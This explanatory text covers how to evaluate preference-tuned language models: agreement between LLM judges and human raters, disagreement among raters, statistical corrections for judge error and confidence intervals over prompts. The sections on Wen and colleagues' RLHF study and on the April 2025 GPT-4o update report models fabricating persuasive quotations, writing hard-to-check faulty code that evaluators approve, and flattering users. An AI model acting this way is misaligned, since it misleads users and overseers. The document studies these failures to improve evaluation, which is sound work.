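How often an LLM judge agrees with people on individual comparisons may not predict how closely it matches their ranking of models, and the same is true of reward models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five LLM judges against existing human votes on 4,000 comparisons among nine systems. The nine systems form 36 pairs. Two judges each ordered two pairs differently from the human ranking, two judges differed on six, and one differed on 15, where a random ranking would differ on 18 on average. A majority vote of all five judges differed on four pairs, more than either of the two best judges.

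Two low-cost judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, matched the human votes more closely than the larger Opus and Sonnet did, so a judge's size is a poor guide to how well it agrees with people. For all five judges, random errors could have produced a ranking as good or bad as the one observed. With only nine systems, the ranking alone can't show whether a judge favours particular systems.

A high correlation between rankings may also come from easy comparisons. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, points out that adding systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for models far apart in quality. Comparing two checkpoints of one policy is at the difficult end of that range.

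### Different raters, different winners

The human standard also depends on whom the evaluator hires. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied 10,461 comparisons of six models' responses, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 per cent of items. On the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers still chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. The rate could be higher on the other items, because items on which raters agree tend to be easier.

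Both groups nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order, partly by luck. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were under 3 points. Jha estimates a 38 per cent chance that the closest pair, only 0.8 points apart, would swap places. Shifts of this size would have an estimated 28 per cent chance of reordering at least one pair on a six-model leaderboard, and an 86 per cent chance on a ten-model one. The estimate is rough because it is based on only six models' shifts, but a policy that wins 51 per cent of comparisons might well lose with different raters.

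Three open-weight LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A claim that a judge agrees with people 80 per cent of the time is therefore incomplete without a description of those people. Neither group is always the right choice. Crowdworkers may be closer to the users of a general chatbot, while experts are more likely to notice a mistake in a tax calculation.

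### Wrong answers that people approve

More raters can't correct an error that most of them miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes such errors more common. They used two tasks with known answers:

- In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
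- In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students with Python experience. They judged outputs from before and after PPO training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. For the reading test, the team trained one policy with a reward model built for the task and another with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team set the reward to 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code.

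| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The team computed the last column only on questions that both models got wrong, to keep the comparison fair. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading test and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

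Evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how it happened. After training, the reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own few tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's more readable attempt passed 58 per cent but failed an evaluator's first test.

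A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. They inspected the code and found that the reading model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training, too little to determine the answer for 86 to 88 per cent of questions. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could not score answers for correctness. Training could therefore reward little besides sounding convincing, and the reading model could not learn to answer correctly.

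When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52 to 50 per cent. When they used the new model but truncated the story as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. They retrained only this set-up, out of three, and did not repeat the human study. In programming, they found that the original training had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen's team told them that the limits on information were deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

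The human measurements are still valid. People with a few minutes per answer approved one model's answers more often, although they were correct no more often, which is enough to show that approval can't replace a check of correctness. The criticism does make the experiment weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. The evaluators also judged one output at a time, so the study doesn't show how much a pairwise win rate would have risen.

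### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading people, and they distinguish paid annotators' judgements from ratings by a product's own users. OpenAI had trouble with user ratings in 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began a rollback that took about a day.

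The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' response over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

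Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

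The case shows that users can respond well to a model in a short test and its developer can still have good reason to withdraw it days later. Win rates from brief comparisons have the same weakness, because a rater may like one flattering reply without seeing the effect of a month of them. But OpenAI published no win rates, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users preferred the update, or whether side-by-side votes favoured it at all. Its accounts also do not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. People also helped to expose the problem, since the testers had noticed something before launch and user feedback was among the signals that led to the rollback.

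### Checks to report beside a win rate

A response can win a comparison without being correct, safe or good for the user over time. Evaluators can use human labels to correct a judge's win rate, but the corrected figure still reflects the raters' mistakes. Correctness, safety and long-term benefit to the user therefore each need their own measurement.

For correctness, evaluators can include prompts with known answers and cross-tabulate the results. Suppose a policy and its baseline answer 200 such prompts.

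| Correct answers | Prompts | Prompts on which raters prefer the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 60 |
| Neither | 64 | 40 |
| Policy only | 16 | 14 |
| Baseline only | 20 | 10 |

The policy wins 62 per cent of comparisons but answers only 58 per cent of prompts correctly, against 60 per cent for the baseline. On 10 of the 20 prompts that only the baseline answered correctly, raters preferred the policy's wrong answer. Those ten pairs are worth reading first because they show which features of a wrong answer persuaded raters.

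If no program can check the answers, experts with sources and no tight time limit are the best substitute. An LLM judge may not be accurate enough. Frick and colleagues tested whether judges could pick the correct answer from two by the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 86 per cent of mathematics pairs but only 54 per cent of programming pairs, when guessing would give 50. With a different judging prompt, its mathematics score fell to 63 per cent. Newer judges will have different rates, so evaluators need to measure them with the exact prompt they plan to use. Reference answers can help. On a small set of mathematics comparisons from 2023, Zheng and colleagues reduced GPT-4's failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20 by first having it solve the problem separately and then showing it that solution.

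Evaluating safety requires prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers, and those answers should be counted separately so that wins on other prompts cannot offset them. The prompts should cover harm to ordinary users as well as misuse. In April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release focused mostly on malicious users, so a model that encouraged a distressed person's worst impulses could pass them.

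Benefit over time is the hardest to measure. A simple first test for sycophancy is to ask the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong answer, and count how often the policy abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. Longer conversations can show whether it keeps giving in under pressure. Neither test shows how weeks of use affect people. To measure that, a developer would have to randomly assign users to the old or new model and later measure something other than whether they liked it, such as whether they finished their work or regretted a decision made on its advice.

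## Correcting a judge's win rate with human labels

A judge adds its own errors to any limits of human preference. Using more prompts does not remove these errors, because a bias towards long answers or familiar text pushes most of them in the same direction.

Two numbers describe a judge's errors in a pairwise comparison. Sensitivity is how often the judge sides with the policy when people do, and specificity is how often it sides with the baseline when people do. Let θ be the true win rate, as judged by people. The judge gives the policy a win either correctly, when people prefer it too, or by mistake, when they don't. Adding the two cases gives

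observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a policy's true win rate against its SFT baseline is 50 per cent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.65. The expected observed win rate is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 60 per cent. With 50 prompts, the usual 95 per cent interval around that figure runs from about 46 to 74 per cent, which includes the true rate. With 10,000 prompts, the interval narrows to 59 to 61 per cent and excludes the true rate, because more prompts reduce sampling error but not the judge's bias.

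The same judge also makes improvements look smaller. A 10-point rise in the true win rate raises the observed rate by only 5 points. The two rates match at 70 per cent, where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel, but the observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. For example, a policy that people prefer 90 per cent of the time has an observed win rate of 80 per cent.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

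Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the tied models, the corrected win rate is (0.60 + 0.65 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.25/0.50, or 50 per cent. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other numbers. Here J is 0.5, and an evaluator who mistakenly estimated the specificity as 0.70 would get a corrected win rate of 55 per cent.

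In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of pairs that both people and the judge have compared. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Its variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where p is the observed rate on n test prompts, q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ pairs on which people preferred the baseline, and q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ pairs on which they preferred the policy. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the corrected win rate. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues first add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count and shift the centre slightly.

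The table works through the example with 1,000 test prompts and 100 labelled pairs of each type.

| Source of uncertainty | Term before division by J² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 0.00024 | 21% |
| Specificity | 0.00057 | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.00032 | 28% |

The terms add up to 0.00113. Dividing by J², which is 0.25, gives a variance of 0.0045 and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the interval runs from 37 to 63 per cent. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 57 to 63. Running the judge on a million more prompts would shrink only the first term and leave an interval of about 38 to 62, so the evaluator would need more human labels to narrow it much further.

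Lee and colleagues also advise on how to divide those labels. For an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

In the example, the rule splits the labels nearly evenly. If the judge's win rate were 80 per cent instead, the rule would assign about 145 of 200 labels to pairs on which people prefer the policy. With unlimited test prompts, that would cut the margin of error from about 12.7 points to 10.8. The team suggests first running a pilot of about ten pairs of each type to get rough error rates.

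This advice is hard to follow with fresh labels, because nobody knows a pair's type until a person has judged it. Choosing pairs by the judge's verdict would distort the error rates the labels are meant to measure. Evaluators still need enough pairs of both types. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of systems that sometimes recommend items missing from a catalogue, had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

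To test the correction, Lee and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena on six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 random splits, they set aside a tenth of the pairs for calibration and estimated each model's win rate from the rest. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 per cent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

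The correction did not always improve the ranking of the six models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected win rates never reproduced the full human ranking, while the corrected ones did in 37 per cent of splits. With GPT-4.1, the uncorrected ranking was right in 86 per cent of splits, but the correction lowered that to 46 per cent because the error rates estimated from so few labels were noisy. When 40 per cent of the pairs were used for calibration, the correction raised the figure from 61 to 75 per cent.

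### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of estimating two error rates, an evaluator can measure how far the judge's average is from people's and subtract the difference. This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to win rates:

estimate = judge's rate on test prompts − (judge's rate on labelled pairs − human rate on labelled pairs)

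Suppose people have labelled 200 randomly chosen pairs from the tied comparison and preferred the policy on 100. The judge picks the policy on 85 of those and, wrongly, on 35 of the other 100. Its win rate for the policy on the labelled pairs is therefore 60 per cent, 10 points above the human rate. Subtracting 10 points from the judge's 60 per cent on the test prompts gives a corrected win rate of 50 per cent.

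PPI handles ties easily because it needs only averages, and a tie can count as half a win. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs more labels when there are ties, because it has to estimate a larger table of error rates showing how often the judge outputs a win, a loss or a tie for each human verdict.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on test prompts − judge's rate on labelled pairs)

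PPI++ is the same as ordinary PPI when λ is 1, and it ignores the judge when λ is 0. Suppose the labelled prompts happen to suit the policy. People prefer the policy on 52 per cent of them, and the judge prefers it on 63 per cent of them but on only 60 per cent of the test prompts. Ordinary PPI subtracts the judge's full 3-point difference from the human figure, giving 49 per cent. PPI++ would set λ to about 0.43 for this judge and estimate 50.7 per cent.

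The next table compares the methods for the tied models, using the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues with 200 labelled pairs and 1,000 other test prompts.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | ±13.2 |
| PPI | 50% | ±7.4 |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±6.1 |

With this judge, ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels is much more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction and slightly more precise than ordinary PPI. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as any of the other methods.

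Another test of the methods used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. A random tenth of the votes, fewer than 50 for each pairing, served as labels. In three of the six combinations of judge and pairing, intervals based on the judge alone never contained the true win rate. The average 90 per cent interval was 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have saved no labels.

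### How many human labels a judge saves

The variance formula for PPI++ shows what a judge is worth. If judging is free and unlimited, m human labels become as informative as

m / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For two tied models and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A judge that agrees with people 65 per cent of the time, as GPT-4 did in AlpacaFarm, makes 100 labels worth about 110. At 80 per cent agreement they are worth 156, and at 85 per cent about 196.

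*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) finds a similar limit. It concludes that for frontier models, which may be as capable as the judge, using a judge helps no more than doubling the human-labelled data would. In the paper's experiments, the judge reduced the need for human labels by even less than this limit suggests.

The Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. When the two models are tied and the judge's error rates are equal, the judge must agree with human labels more than about 85 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with Arena votes on one model, Alpaca-13B, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval's easier prompts, GPT-4.1-mini passed the threshold when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

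The guarantee that PPI++ will do no worse than human labels alone also holds only for large samples. With very few labels, the estimate of λ is unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for such corrections, cites evidence that PPI can then perform worse than classical methods, and sets a minimum of 15 labels.

### What the corrections assume

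If the labelled pairs are a random sample of the comparison under evaluation, Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ are both valid, and PPI++ is the better choice. But Rogan-Gladen can reuse old labels, because it assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set and the test prompts. The true win rate may differ between the two.

Suppose the labels come from an older policy that people preferred only 30 per cent of the time. With the same error rates, the judge's win rate for that policy would have been 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35, or 50 per cent, so PPI would estimate that the judge overstates win rates by 20 points. Subtracting 20 points from the new, tied policy's 60 per cent would give 40 per cent, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 50. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage of Rogan-Gladen in simulations that kept the judge's error rates fixed.

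Establishing that error rates stay fixed is harder. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs drawn from peer reviews and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The study lists the assumption of constant rates among its limitations. Its judge was very accurate, with a J of 0.84, so moderate changes in those rates would distort the corrected win rate less than they would with a weaker judge.

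### When error rates differ between models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, objects to shared calibration, the practice of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and using them to correct another's. His analysis concerns accuracy, where a judge marks each answer right or wrong. Sensitivity is then the share of right answers the judge accepts, and specificity the share of wrong answers it rejects. If model A is corrected with error rates measured on model B, the error in A's estimated accuracy is

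[θ_A × (sensitivity_A − sensitivity_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (specificity_A − specificity_B)] / J_B

where θ_A is A's true accuracy. A small J makes any mismatch worse. PPI++ does not escape the problem, because Fiedler shows that if it borrows labels from another model, the only λ that removes the bias under constant error rates is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. When he held J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other, the bias of the shared correction grew steadily. Once the two values of J differed by 0.3, the corrected gap was more biased than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model produced intervals with close to the intended 95 per cent coverage.

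He then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. He used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, while PPI++ used the same total number of labels split between the two models. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

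| Subject and judge | True gap | Judge alone | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it far behind Qwen, with intervals for the difference that excluded zero. Mistral Large, the judge, accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's right answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. A correction based on Qwen's rate therefore counted many of Gemma's right answers as wrong and estimated its accuracy at 24 per cent, when the true figure was 77 per cent.

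With separate error rates for each model, the correction no longer confidently reversed the ranking, but the Rogan-Gladen interval with Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the gap. The labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma, and the judge was too weak to correct much for that.

Fiedler proposes two checks to run before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is to estimate J for each model, with a confidence interval, because a low J makes the estimates unstable. The second is to estimate ΔJ, the difference between the two models' J values, because a value clearly different from zero means the models should not share a calibration. Both checks showed clear problems in biology, where, with Mistral Large, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13.

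The shared correction can be wrong even when the checks pass. In maths, J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and the intervals for ΔJ included zero, yet the correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were practically tied. An uncorrected gap can also be accurate by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, and the gap was nearly right only because the two errors were almost equal.

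Checking ΔJ also requires human labels for both models, which offsets much of the labeling that shared calibration saves. Fiedler suggests that evaluators can share a calibration in later comparisons once they have shown that a judge's error rates are stable across a given set of models.

### Comparing a tuned policy with its SFT model

Fiedler's data are accuracies, so his percentages do not apply to win rates. His objection applies directly if a developer has a judge grade the SFT model and the tuned policy separately. If the judge compares their responses head to head, the developer has only one win rate to correct, but a similar problem arises if the judge's error rates come from a different comparison, such as one with an earlier checkpoint.

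Preference training changes length, formatting and tone, and these affect a judge's mistakes. Suppose that early in training, the policy and the SFT model write answers of similar length, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75. By the end, the policy writes longer answers that the judge likes too much, so its sensitivity is 0.85 and its specificity 0.65. If the two models are truly tied, the judge reports 60 per cent. Correcting this with the old error rates gives

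(0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.70

The correction has doubled the error. ΔJ would not reveal the problem, because J is 0.5 in both cases. Any growing bias towards the policy's style raises a pairwise judge's sensitivity and lowers its specificity. For win rates, developers therefore need to compare the two error rates as well as J.

Some evidence suggests that error rates vary in real pairwise comparisons. In the Arena test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 was the policy throughout, and GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 0.74 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 when it was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 when it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on only a few dozen labels, so chance could explain part of the spread. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, even people's error rates changed after the model was trained.

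Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the corrected results. This would help with length, but a developer may not know which other features matter. Collecting more labels does not help if they come from the wrong comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the results for two experimental conditions with error rates from an audit of 288 items, and the interval for their difference ran from −15 to +20 points. A larger audit would have narrowed the interval without showing that the audit's error rates applied to the test items.

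The safest course is to draw the labelled pairs at random from the comparison the developer will report, and to apply PPI++. A developer who wants to correct the win rates of two checkpoints against the SFT model should label a random sample of pairs from each comparison. If both samples use the same prompts, some of the random error from the choice of prompts cancels in the difference between the two win rates.

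## Confidence intervals over prompts

The choice of prompts adds random error to every win rate, even one corrected with human labels. Another 500 prompts from the same source would give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval over prompts estimates how much the figure would vary if the evaluator repeated the comparison on new prompts with the same trained policy, baseline and judge.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population and estimates the average score over that population. Few benchmarks are random samples. If a developer writes 500 prompts by hand, the interval applies to further prompts that the same developer might have written, which could be quite unlike the ones users send.

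The interval also leaves out judge error and variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues point out that Miller's method assumes the verdicts are true. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the effect of ignoring the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. In safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than those that included these choices. On Chatbot Arena data, the usual 95 per cent intervals became less likely to contain the true value as the dataset grew, because extra data don't reduce the error from the choice of judge or instructions.

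### The standard error of a win rate

Let v be the judge's verdict on one prompt, with a tie counting as 0.5. If the n prompts are independent, the standard error of the win rate is

SE = √[Var(v)/n]

If the judge always picks a winner, v is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then v² equals v, so the variance is p − p², and

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

A win rate of 55 per cent on 500 prompts has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent verdicts roughly follows a normal distribution, in which 95 per cent of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 55 ± 4.4, or 50.6 to 59.4 per cent. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts give a margin of about ±3.5 points for win rates near 50 per cent, so a win rate of 53 per cent there is compatible with a tie.

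Ties reduce the variance of a verdict. With 200 wins, 150 losses and 150 ties, the win rate is still 55 per cent, but the variance is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.55² = 0.17 instead of 0.25, and the margin falls from ±4.4 to ±3.6 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore compute the variance from the verdicts themselves. Miller criticises the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models for applying the p(1 − p) formula to fractional scores, because the formula tends to make their intervals too wide.

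The general formula also works for reward scores. Policy Q in the earlier table lost 0.2 on each of 90 prompts and gained 3.8 on each of the other 10. Its score changes have a standard deviation of 1.2, so the standard error on 100 prompts is 0.12. Its mean gain is 0.2 ± 0.24, an interval that includes zero.

### Small samples and lopsided results

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that intervals based on the central limit theorem are too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 per cent of the time.

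The clearest failure is a policy that wins on all 20 of 20 prompts. The formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate θ that satisfies

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √[θ(1 − θ)/n]

The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each candidate win rate, so 20 wins out of 20 give a 95 per cent interval from 84 to 100 per cent. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior gives nearly the same result, and a version with three outcomes (win, tie and loss) can handle ties.

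The ordinary 95 per cent interval is only slightly inaccurate for most headline win rates. With 100 prompts, it contains the true rate 94 per cent of the time when that rate is 50 per cent, but 88 per cent of the time when the rate is 95 per cent. The Wilson interval therefore matters most for rates near 0 or 100 per cent, such as the share of dangerous answers, and for win rates on small categories of prompts.

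### How many prompts to use

An evaluation has 80 per cent power if its interval would exclude 50 per cent in four out of five repetitions. For this, the true lead has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If δ is the distance between the true win rate p and 50 per cent, the number of prompts needed is

n = 2.80² × p(1 − p)/δ²

| True win rate | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
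| 53% | about 2,170 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |

Halving a policy's lead over its baseline roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. With 500 prompts and a true win rate of 55 per cent, the power is 61 per cent, so about four in ten such evaluations would fail to separate the policy from its baseline.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, suggests publishing a resolution ratio, the number of prompts used divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 per cent power. A 55 per cent win rate on 500 prompts gives a ratio of about 0.64. The confidence interval excludes 50 per cent, but 500 prompts are too few to detect a gap of that size with 80 per cent power. A ratio below 1 doesn't mean the two models are equal. For a single comparison, the ratio adds no information to the p-value (the chance of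 a gap at least this large if the models were tied), but it is easier to use when planning the next evaluation. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models had a ratio below 1.

### Averaging verdicts on the same prompt

An evaluator who judges 500 prompts with the responses in both orders has 1,000 verdicts but only 500 independent observations, because the two verdicts on each prompt share that prompt and usually the same pair of responses. The evaluator should average the two verdicts for each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages. The same applies when the evaluator samples several responses per prompt or repeats judge calls.

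Extra responses still help. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's random sampling. With K responses per prompt,

SE² = [variance between prompts + (average variance within a prompt)/K]/n

Suppose the policy's chance of winning is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across prompts. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the average variance within a prompt is 1/6. For 500 prompts, the standard errors are:

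| Responses per prompt | Correct standard error | If all verdicts counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The evaluator needs more prompts to bring the correct standard error below 1.3 points, no matter how many responses they sample. The values in the last column have no such limit, so they greatly overstate the benefit of repeated sampling.

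Repeated judge calls on one stored response reduce only the noise from the judge. Sampling new responses from both models and judging each new pair once also reduces the noise from the models' sampling. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model under evaluation and can make its scores vary more from question to question.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over the two response orders can also make the standard error misleadingly small. The Gemma judge reversed 79 per cent of its verdicts when the order was swapped, and every reversal counts as a tie, so its standard error would be only about 1 percentage point on 500 prompts with a win rate near 50 per cent.

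### Related prompts

Prompts are not independent if they share a source, such as a document, a template or one user's conversation. MT-Bench's two-turn questions, for example, give 160 verdicts but only 80 clusters. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data:

SE = (1/n) × √{Σ over clusters [Σ within cluster (v − W)]²}

where W is the win rate. The inner sum adds up how far each verdict in a cluster is from the average. If the verdicts in a cluster tend to go the same way, these deviations accumulate before the formula squares them, and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel.

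Miller found that, for Anthropic models, accounting for clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats questions in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

For clusters of equal size m, a simpler formula gives the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

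design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same cluster. Suppose the 500 prompts consist of five variants of each of 100 templates, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the evaluation is only as precise as one with 278 independent prompts. The interval for a 55 per cent win rate widens to between 49.2 and 60.8 per cent, which includes a tie at 50 per cent.

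Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Across repeated draws, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals were about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

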